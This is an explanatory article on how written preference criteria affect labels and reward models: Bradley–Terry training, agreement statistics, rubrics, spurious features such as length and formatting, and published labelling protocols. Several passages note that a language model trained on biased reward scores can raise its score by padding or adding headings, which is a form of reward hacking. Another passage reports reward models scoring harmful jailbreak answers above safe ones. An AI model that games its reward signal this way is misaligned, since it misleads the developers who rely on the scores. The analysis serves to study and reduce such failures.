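# Explicit preference criteria in labelling data for reward models

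## Preference labels, reward models and written criteria

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model can also pick the best of several finished responses. It learns its scoring rule from preference pairs instead of using a rule written by hand. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label that marks one response as better. The annotator who assigns the label may be a person or a language model.

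Annotators always judge by some standard, but they often leave no record of it. An unrecorded standard is a hidden criterion. Explicit preference criteria are written statements of what should make one response better than another. Some labelling projects give them to annotators before judging starts. Writing criteria takes time and money, so it matters whether they improve the labels and the reward models trained on those labels.

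### From a prompt to a score

An example prompt is "Plan a walking tour of the old town for a group of elderly visitors." Response A is short and plain, with a flat route and several places to sit. Response B is twice as long, with headings, bold type and a route that climbs two hundred steps.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a pair would be labelled in a dataset of about 40,000 pairs from the chip company NVIDIA. The team took prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected responses to each from two different models in a pool of 17. Three to five annotators then independently rated each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, and one such vote removed the pair. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three ratings closest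 to each other. They discarded the pair if these ratings were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. So if four annotators gave the walking tour pair −2, −2, −1 and 2, the team would drop the 2, average the rest to about −1.7, and label the pair −2, meaning that response A is better.

Many projects then drop the strength of the preference as well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that early work with an eight-point scale still reduced the judgments to a binary signal before training. In that case, the reward model receives only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

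The usual way to learn from such data is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e to the power r gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

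Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A. Engineers typically build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that annotators prefer A is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual label. In the walking tour example, annotators preferred A, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they had preferred B, the loss would have been about 1.31, and the correction to the scores would have been almost three times as large and in the opposite direction.

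The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A score can therefore rank responses to one prompt but has no fixed meaning across prompts. The formula also leaves out the annotators' reasons, so the loss is the same whether they chose response A for its benches, its brevity or its tone.

### Spurious features and shortcut learning

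A spurious feature is a property that correlates with preferred responses in the data but doesn't make them better. Length is the usual example. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) similarly describes such features as attributes that predict labels without tracking quality. Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on spurious features because they predict the labels.

Suppose the longer response wins in 70% of a dataset's pairs, because annotators like thorough responses and these tend to be long. A reward model could score responses on length alone, giving the longer one in each pair 0.85 points more. It would then predict a 70% chance that the longer response wins, and its average loss would fall to 0.61, from the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. Training measures only this loss, so the model would improve by that measure without learning anything about walking tours.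 Given the two responses above, it would pick the one with the steps because it is longer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in real preference data, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew. Formatting can have a similar effect. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) treats length differences between paired responses as a trivial shortcut, and finds that markers such as bold type account for most of the structural difference between the responses in one dataset. Its evidence on formatting is correlational, because the experimenters did not vary those markers during training.

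Length is sometimes a valid reason to prefer a response, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work in which balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Someone asking for a full day's itinerary wants more text than someone asking for a street name. A criterion specific to each prompt could account for that difference, which a single rule for the whole dataset cannot do.

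### Agreement and accuracy

The easiest check on labels is to have two annotators judge the same pairs and count the matches. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put this raw agreement at about 65% for binary preference questions. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

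kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each response wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a raw agreement of 65% gives a kappa of 0.30.

Kappa's correction for chance matters most when one answer dominates. Suppose two annotators check 100 responses against a criterion, each answering "no" 95 times, and they agree on 92. Chance alone would produce about 90.5 matches, so kappa is only 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports that three language models marked nearly every answer in one category "false". Their percentage agreement was high, but kappa was low because they did not agree on which answers deserved a "true".

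For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

Agreement figures also depend on which judgments a project removed before computing them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference after removing outlying judgments and pairs with large disagreements. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for preference labels from the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset and 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. The lower figures are probably closer to the agreement between two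 randomly chosen annotators.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators' agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project. The team had clarified the guidelines for edge cases, but it had also kept only the three closest judgments and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. The figures therefore don't show how much of the rise came from the clearer guidelines.

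Even unfiltered agreement differs from label accuracy, which is how often labels match a standard set independently of the annotators being tested. If all the annotators are biased towards long responses, they will agree on the two hundred steps. Language models used as annotators, known as LLM judges, share errors of this kind. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the paper's own figure. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges.

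Accuracy is straightforward to measure when the right answer is known in advance. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored 102 pairs of database entries on whether both referred to the same thing. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.902. The study also compared their scores with the known answers, and true matches scored 7.9 points higher on average than false ones.

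Preference pairs seldom come with a known correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a checked mathematical result or a trusted human label. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as the share of pairs on which a judge picks the response that the human label prefers, so the score is only as reliable as those labels.

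Annotators can also disagree without either making a mistake. Pitis and colleagues point out that the better response to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. Two annotators who imagine different people asking can therefore prefer different responses and both be right. A criterion that names the intended reader would resolve the disagreement. A criterion to prefer the tour with the most sights would also make annotators agree, but on the wrong response.

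### What written criteria look like

Criteria take several forms, and the words "guideline" and "rubric" do not always mean the same thing from one study to the next.

The most common form of explicit preference criteria is a general guideline for the whole project. The instructions that OpenAI released for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, are a well-known example. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators penalise responses in the wrong language and check whether code has enough comments. Guidelines this general do not cover the details of individual prompts, and they tend to use broad words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who share values can still disagree about what "helpful" means. Some projects deliberately leave room for judgment. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch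 Report Generation* (2026) gave 16 annotators four dimensions for comparing reports but no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade the dimensions off against each other.

Annotators can instead rate each response on named attributes. For HelpSteer2, they rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity rating helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. However, the attributes overlap considerably, with a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness.

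A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt or task. Rubrics in RubricBench have two to ten yes/no items, usually four to six. One of the benchmark's examples is a walking tour for the elderly, for which the rubric would include rest breaks and accessible routes even though the prompt mentions neither. Rubric items can also be weighted. *Rubricon* (2026) describes HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, for which physicians wrote the items and weighted them by importance.

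A guideline can be narrower still and apply to only one pair. In the first stage of the project described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write a guideline for each pair, along with a list of desired qualities. For the walking tour, the guideline might be to prefer the route that a person with a stick could finish and to ignore the headings.

Finally, annotators may explain a choice they have already made. HelpSteer3-Preference collected a justification of 10 to 50 words with each judgment. Such a justification can reveal part of an unstated criterion, but it does not commit the annotator to a criterion in advance, and the annotator may have thought of it only after choosing.

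### When the criteria are written, and where they go

Response-blind criteria are written from the prompt alone, before anyone has seen the responses. Zhang and colleagues required this for RubricBench so that annotators could not fit the rubric to a response they already liked. However, someone who writes criteria this way may miss what separates the two responses. For example, nobody would think to write "does not cross the bridge that closed last year" before seeing a response with a route over that bridge.

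Response-aware criteria, which are written after the responses are seen, can name such differences. *CriticGen* (2026) generates a separate rubric for each answer to a question and treats this variation as a necessary property of its method. This would be awkward for a preference pair, since two responses with different rubrics are no longer judged by the same criteria.

Many response-aware methods also reveal an earlier label to the model that writes the criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates rubrics from the prompt and the chosen and rejected responses, to bring out the qualities that distinguish stronger answers. The instructions in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tell a language model which response won and ask for two to six criteria that the winner satisfies better. This works well if the earlier label was right. If an annotator had picked response B for its length, the model would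 still have to write criteria that favour B, such as "covers at least eight sights". The next annotator to apply that criterion would repeat the error, and agreement would rise. The pair guidelines in Skywork-Reward-V2 carry the same risk, because models wrote them from pairs in which the chosen response was already marked. Human annotators edited and verified the guidelines for the part of the data that they checked themselves.

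Projects also differ in how they use criteria after labelling. Liu and colleagues use theirs to guide annotators, then train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on only the prompts, responses and labels. The criteria can therefore benefit that reward model only through the labels or the selection of pairs.

In other work, the criteria become training data. The HelpSteer2 reward models learn to predict the five attribute ratings, and OpenRubrics supplies prompts with rubrics to train models that write rubrics. Pitis and colleagues include the criterion in the input of a criteria-conditioned reward model, which can reverse its ranking of two responses when the criterion changes. A person or another model must supply a suitable criterion each time the reward model scores a response.

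### Two questions

Does writing down the criteria for each comparison before labelling make the labels more accurate? Accuracy has to be judged by an independent standard, since even a bad criterion can raise agreement among labellers.

Better labels may not make reward models rely less on length, formatting and other spurious features. Even if every wrong label in a dataset were corrected, the longer response might still win two times out of three, so length would still help predict the label. The cleanest test of whether written criteria reduce this reliance would be to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with labels made under the criteria and one with labels made without them, and compare the models on pairs in which the worse response is longer or better formatted.

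In early trials, Liu and colleagues reported that language models labelled pairs better when the preference was specified in advance. They also reported that these specifications could help keep reward models from learning spurious correlations, such as a reliance on text format. They gave no figures for either effect and left the findings out of the main paper, calling them under-studied.

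## Theory: how unstated criteria let spurious features into a reward model

A reward model that scores the longer walking tour higher, despite its steps, could have learned to do so in any of four ways. Annotators may have applied opposite hidden criteria, so that their labels cancelled out on everything except the headings. Annotators may have liked headings. The better tours in the training data may have tended to be longer. Or the two tours in each pair may have differed in so many ways that length explained the label as well as anything else.

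Written criteria should help with some of these more than others. A criterion can change labels that are wrong or inconsistent, but if the labels are already right, a criterion that only the annotators see doesn't change the training data.

Most of the theory concerns a simplified model that scores a response by adding up weighted features, such as detail and formatting. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this simplification to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Here, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as it does for a Bradley–Terry reward model with weighted features. Real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features, so the calculations below show how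 each route works but can't predict how large its effect will be in practice.

### Annotators who apply opposite criteria

Suppose half of a project's annotators think a good answer is thorough and the other half think it is brief. Both groups judge carefully, but nobody records which criterion they used for each label.

This illustration uses invented numbers. In every pair, one response is more detailed and one, possibly the same one, is better formatted. Half the labels use detail as the criterion and half use brevity, and each label matches its criterion 90% of the time. Under both criteria, the better-formatted response wins 60% of the time.

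The calculation also needs an independence assumption: within each half of the data, once we know which response won, its level of detail tells us nothing more about its formatting. The fitted weight on each feature is then

weight = ln(share of pairs in which the feature matches the label / share in which it does not)

In the pooled data, the more detailed response wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of the time, so the weight on detail is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The weight on formatting is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The reward model therefore scores responses on formatting alone, even though every annotator was judging detail.

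Now suppose the project tells everyone to reward detail, and they follow this criterion 90% of the time. The weight on detail becomes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the weight on formatting stays at 0.41. If they split unevenly between the two criteria, the result falls in between.

| Criteria behind the labels | Detailed response wins | Weight on detail | Weight on formatting | Formatting's share of total weight |
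|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half detail, half brevity | 50% | 0 | 0.41 | 100% |
| Three quarters detail, one quarter brevity | 70% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 32% |
| All detail | 90% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 16% |

When a plain, detailed response is compared with a brief, well-formatted one, the pooled model gives the formatted response a 60% chance of winning. The model trained under one criterion gives the detailed response an 86% chance, since 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79 and sigmoid(1.79) = 0.86. The criterion reduces formatting's share of the score, but when two responses are equally detailed, the second model still gives the better-formatted one a higher score. A language model trained on these scores could therefore gain 0.41 by adding headings to every answer.

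These figures depend on the independence assumption, which implies that the more detailed response is also the better-formatted one in 58% of the pairs in one half of the data and 42% in the other. That would be odd if both groups had labelled similar pairs. Suppose instead that detail and formatting are unrelated across the pairs, and that each annotator gives detail a weight of either +2.20 or −2.20 and formatting a weight of 0.41. Pooling still cancels the weight on detail to 0, but it also reduces the weight on formatting to about 0.15, because the annotators' strong and opposite views on detail act as noise. Fixing the criterion would then raise formatting's weight from 0.15 to 0.41, even as its share of the total weight fell to 16%. If an audit measured only how many points a heading adds, the criterion would appear to have made things worse.

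Written criteria can help most when labellers' unstated criteria are opposed, provided the written ones settle the disagreement. If labellers disagree about detail, "prefer the more detailed response" settles it, but "prefer the more helpful response" lets both groups keep labelling as before. A project could also keep both criteria, record which one applied to each label, and give that record to a criteria-conditioned reward model, which could then reward detail under one criterion and penalise it under the other.

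### Pooled labels as a vote

Real annotators' preferences rarely cancel exactly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in the general case. They define hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as a hidden criterion, an annotator's identity or a lapse of judgment. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the other responses in the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

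Borda counts can rank a response above one that most annotators prefer. Suppose the pool holds a short tour, a good long tour and a mediocre long tour. Sixty per cent of annotators value brevity and rank them in that order. The other 40% value detail, so they put the good long tour first, the mediocre one second and the short one last. The short tour beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. The good long tour beats the short one only 40% of the time but always beats the mediocre one, for a count of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the good long tour above the short one, although 60% of annotators prefer the short one. Including the mediocre tour, which nobody ranks first, shifts the result in favour of length.

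*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick an option that beats every other head to head as a known problem with Borda counting. It also warns that averaging can erase rare but important preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of the comparisons. A preference label records which response won, but not how much the difference mattered.

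Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. In general, however, no deterministic method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise labels can't identify the hidden types of annotator behind them, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more responses to do so. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that reward training recovers a single annotator's preferences if that annotator chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but can go badly wrong when a mixed population supplied the labels.

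The Borda result depends on how a project collects and weights its labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also ensure this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined HH-RLHF, a real dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves combined, with nothing in the combined data to show which criterion each label reflected. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for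 25.1%. They also fitted models that estimate a range of scores for each response. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The criteria had been written down, and the damage came from leaving them out of the combined training data.

If everyone applies the same criterion correctly, the Borda ranking is the ranking by that criterion, but someone still has to choose the criterion. Annotators would again prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant if they were instructed to favour information low-income students need, but not if they were instructed to favour what most users like.

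### Annotators who favour the surface feature

Annotators may agree with each other and still reward the wrong feature. Moya and colleagues call it "mean spurious bias" when the winning response has, on average, more of a spurious feature than the losing one. They show that the model starts giving weight to such a feature at the first training step.

One cause is time pressure, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that annotators working under it may fall back on superficial features. Another cause is personal taste. *BA-DPO* (2026) models a liking for length as a bonus added to a response's score, and the size of the bonus varies by annotator. In its experiments, correcting for length left the bias towards a second attribute in place.

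A written criterion should help if it changes what annotators do. If formatting wins 60% of the time in the illustration above only because annotators like it, a criterion that leads them to disregard it would lower the match rate to 50% and the weight to 0. If they comply only partly and the rate falls to 55%, the weight is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, about half its original value.

Annotators may find it hard to follow a stated criterion, though. An annotator who tries to judge accuracy alone may still find a neatly formatted answer more accurate, without noticing why. The *BA-DPO* result also suggests that an instruction to ignore length would not reduce a preference for bullet points. A criterion such as "prefer the more professional response" would probably strengthen the formatting bias by giving annotators a reason to reward headings.

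### Better responses that happen to be longer

Even perfect labels can teach a model to reward length, because thorough answers tend to be long.

Moya and colleagues include this case in their analysis under the name "correlation leakage". For one substance feature and one spurious feature, their equation says that the spurious weight is proportional to

V × m_s − K × m_c

where m_s and m_c are the winner's average advantage in the spurious feature and in substance, V is the average squared difference in substance, and K is the average product of the two differences. The second term subtracts the part of the spurious feature's advantage that its correlation with substance can explain. Moya and colleagues prove that some spurious weight generally remains if there is either a mean bias or a correlation. The equation is an approximation that holds when the differences between scores are small.

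As an exception to this theorem, the two terms cancel exactly if annotators judge by substance alone, the model can measure substance perfectly, and its formula matches how annotators choose. Length then adds no information, so its weight is zero. A correlation between length and quality therefore does harm mainly when the model has trouble measuring quality directly.

Reward models often have this problem, because counting words is much easier than checking whether a route has steps. In another example with invented numbers, every label is correct. The reward model correctly identifies the response with more substance in 75% of pairs, and the longer response is the better one in 65%. If these two signals err independently, the model gives its estimate of substance a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and length a weight of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Length gets more than a third of the total weight,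 although no annotator rewarded it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a similar situation with real text. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated every label from one explicit criterion, a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction following three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, and tested the reward models on pairs in which the response that was better on one quality tended to be worse on the other. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation across the whole dataset was 0.63, so strong correlations also occur outside artificial examples.

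That experiment shows that a consistent criterion can't separate two features that usually occur together in the data. It isn't direct evidence about formatting, because both qualities in the experiment were legitimate.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Moya and colleagues divide a deployed model's error into a part that shrinks with more training data and a part that remains because the correlations have changed. They trained a language model to choose between hotels described by useful attributes, such as price and distance, and irrelevant ones, such as lobby size. In the training data, the irrelevant attributes were correlated with better hotels. Accuracy was 92% on pairs like those in training, 74% when the correlation disappeared and 64% when it reversed.

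They improved these results by adding ties, pairs of about equal quality that differ in the irrelevant attributes, and choosing each winner at random. Accuracy stayed at 92% on similar pairs, and rose to 83% without the correlation and 87% with it reversed. The random labels teach the model that lobby size doesn't predict the winner. *Selective Tie Learning* reports a later experiment with 500 ties in a similar hotel task. Accuracy under reversed correlations reached 92.1% when the researchers picked the ties on which the model's preference was strongest, compared with 74.6% when they picked ties at random.

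Written criteria could help with this remedy indirectly. Annotators who know the criterion can recognise when two responses satisfy it equally well, and the project can keep such pairs as ties instead of forcing a choice. Developers can also use the criterion to decide which features to vary independently when they generate responses. But if a project only uses its criteria to check labels that were already correct, the labels will stay the same and the reward model will rely on length as much as before.

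### One label, many differences

A preference label carries at most one bit of information, while two responses can differ in hundreds of ways. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can predict every label from colour alone. It may then score a small red box above a large blue one.

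Telling annotators to prefer the larger box would change nothing, because they already do. The training data would contain the same pairs with the same labels, and colour would still explain the labels as well as size does. To separate the two, the criterion has to affect something other than the labels, such as the choice of pairs or the input to the reward model.

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues gave the model the reason for each label ("the cube is larger"). Their method splits the model's representation of each robot movement into a part that aligns with the stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to account for the preference. In a version with two tasks, they then swapped the colours of the cubes. An ordinary model trained on both tasks picked the right movement in 60% of pairs on one task and 82% on the other, while the best version of the new method reached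 82% and 94%. Supplying the right reasons wasn't enough by itself, since a simpler method that used them only as an extra training signal reached 62% and 80%, about the same as using no reasons.

The experiments involved simulated robots and automatically generated reasons that were always correct. Reasons from human annotators would be less reliable.

### Causal confusion and the limits of test accuracy

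Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the cause of a preference instead of on the cause itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks, using up to 52,326 labelled comparisons. The reward models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out labels correctly, but robots trained to maximise the learned rewards succeeded at reaching a target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for robots trained on the true reward. The success rates were 60% compared with 99% for feeding a patient, and 1% compared with 97% for scratching an itch.

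In the feeding task, most of the training examples showed the spoon approaching the patient's face from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which can go below zero, instead of a smaller absolute distance. It therefore gave even higher rewards for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The held-out comparisons didn't expose the error because they contained few such movements. Similarly, a reward model for text can score well on ordinary preference pairs while relying on length, if length also predicts the labels in those pairs.

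Tien and colleagues also tested noisy labels, which made the learned behaviour much worse while test accuracy stayed high. This gives some reason to expect that more consistent labelling would help. Hiding a relevant feature was more harmful. When the reward model's input no longer included the food on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, and the model put more weight on irrelevant joint angles. A robot trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99% of the time. On the itch-scratching task, more data and a larger model didn't solve the problem, but giving the reward model a direct indicator of whether the robot had scratched the itch improved performance sharply.

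That indicator resembles a rubric item because it replaces a complicated judgment with a simple check. The comparison supports using criteria that the reward model can see and verify. However, these were small networks that took physical measurements as input, and a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge of what text means.

Telling the reward model which criterion applies can also fail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried this in a second experiment, using HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels so that they could judge any pair for helpfulness or harmlessness. When the training data always paired the helpfulness criterion with one type of prompt and the harmlessness criterion with the other, all three model designs scored just below 55% on the reverse combinations. The models could fit the training data without learning what each criterion meant, because the prompt type already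 indicated which one applied. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed criteria and prompt types more evenly, and designs that processed the text separately from the criterion did better.

Projects that write a new criterion for every prompt could have the same problem, since each prompt then appears with only one criterion. Labelling some prompts under two or more criteria would make the criteria more useful to the model for predicting the labels.

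### What a wrong or vague criterion costs

So far, the criterion has mostly been the right one. Pitis and colleagues derived a bound that shows what happens when the criterion is wrong. They use "context" to mean whatever would settle an ambiguous preference, such as who is asking or which criterion applies.

Let T(c) be the true difference in value between two responses in context c, and M(c) the difference that a model predicts in that context. If the right context is c but the model assumes g, its error is the distance between T(c) and M(g). Adding and subtracting M(c) gives

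|T(c) − M(g)| = |T(c) − M(c) + M(c) − M(g)|

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

|T(c) − M(g)| ≤ |T(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(g)|

The first term on the right-hand side is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is the change in its prediction when it assumes the wrong context.

For the walking tour, suppose the flat route is truly 2 points better for elderly visitors. The model would predict 1.5 points if it were told who was coming, but it assumes a hiking club and predicts −1. Of its 3-point error, 0.5 comes from poor judgment and 2.5 from the wrong context. Better judgment about hikers wouldn't help, but a criterion that named the visitors could remove most of the error. If hikers also preferred the flat route by 1.5 points, mistaking the visitors for hikers would add no error.

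The same reasoning applies to an annotator who must guess what a project wants. A wrong criterion, such as "prefer the tour with the most sights", can make the second term large even when annotators apply it perfectly and a reward model predicts their labels well.

A vague criterion leaves several contexts open. For this case, Pitis and colleagues give a second bound, in which p(z) is the true probability of each context z and q(z) is the probability that the model gives it:

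error ≤ sum of p(z) × |T(z) − M(z)| + sum of |M(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|

Suppose 80% of the people who ask for such a tour are elderly and 20% are hikers, but the model assumes an even split. If the predicted differences are 1.5 and −1, the second sum is 1.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.75. "Prefer the more helpful tour" doesn't specify who is walking, so it doesn't reduce this figure. The formula also shows that wrong assumptions matter most where preferences are strong.

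A more specific criterion makes a pair of responses easier to judge, but the criterion itself is harder to choose. With no added context, all the difficulty lies in judging the pair. At the other extreme, the criterion "the preferred response is A" makes judging trivial, but whoever writes it must already know the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. In their experiments, specific criteria helped models more than broader scenarios did.

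This is an upper bound, and the actual error can be smaller when the two parts offset each other, so a better criterion won't necessarily improve every label. The bound still separates whether annotators apply the criterion correctly from whether it is the right criterion, and a project can check both.

### How large each route is in real data

None of these results measures how much of a reward model's reliance on length or formatting comes from each route. Moya and colleagues controlled their data because substance and spurious features are entangled in real preferences, and *Selective Tie Learning* has the same limitation. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that deployed reward models typically rely on several spurious features that correlate with each other and each carry some information about quality. A longer response may therefore win because of the annotator's taste, better content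 or both.

The evidence from people's ratings is inconclusive. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed how people rated AI responses within the same conversation. The identity of the model and the position of its response explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding seven measured text features raised the explained share to 22.6%, and adding further features that the survey hadn't asked about raised it to 25.6%. The remaining variation could reflect substance that the features missed, hidden criteria or noise. Length also had a larger effect on ratings when the prompt was longer, so at least part of its effect depended on the request.

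Labelling the same pairs with and without a written criterion would help identify how a spurious feature gets into a reward model. The criterion should change labels where annotators had been applying opposite standards or rewarding a surface feature. It should change few labels where the better response also happened to be longer, or where the annotator had the right reason but the label couldn't convey it. In both of those cases, a reward model could still rely on length.

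## Labelling protocols: what annotators are told and what the records show

A labelling protocol sets out what annotators read, what they decide and in what order, and which labels the project keeps. Protocols range from little more than the word "helpful" to rules so detailed that a formula picks the winner. Published records describe the instructions and often give agreement figures, but they rarely include labels for the same pairs from annotators who weren't given the criteria.

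### Three protocols from 2022

Anthropic gave crowdworkers very loose instructions for labelling its helpfulness and harmlessness data, HH-RLHF. The crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to their intuition, so the instructions allowed one crowdworker to take "helpful" to mean thorough and another to take it to mean brief. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

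OpenAI's written instructions for the roughly 40 contractors on its InstructGPT project defined a good response as helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful included not rambling. In borderline cases, contractors asked themselves which response they would rather receive from someone trying to help them with the task. When the three aims conflicted, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first while labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A pair in which the more helpful response was less truthful could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

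DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow, including one against pretending to be human. Annotators still compared responses for overall quality. In separate sessions, each annotator received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind's researchers said they used this design because asking about one rule at a time produces more targeted judgments than asking about harm in general, and because the answers can train an efficient reward model that takes the rule as part of its input.

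Each rule judgment about Sparrow comes with the rule it applies to, so a label about medical advice can't cancel out a label about threats, as opposing labels can in pooled data. But the judgment only covers whether Sparrow broke that rule. Someone still has to decide how much a broken rule should count against a more useful answer. DeepMind did this by combining the scores of a rule model and a preference model.

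### Ordered priorities for a whole project

HelpSteer3-Preference has a single guideline for most of its data, with a few additions for code and for languages other than English. Annotators first skip prompts that the project excludes, such as requests for medical or legal advice. They then rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Finally, they rank the two responses, and Wang and colleagues put the criteria for this ranking in order:

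1. Overall helpfulness, which should match the ranking and determine its strength.
2. Correctness and completeness, especially following instructions and getting facts right.
3. Coherence and clarity, including useful formatting.
4. Length, normally only when the responses tie on everything above.
5. Complexity of language, also normally only as a tie-breaker.

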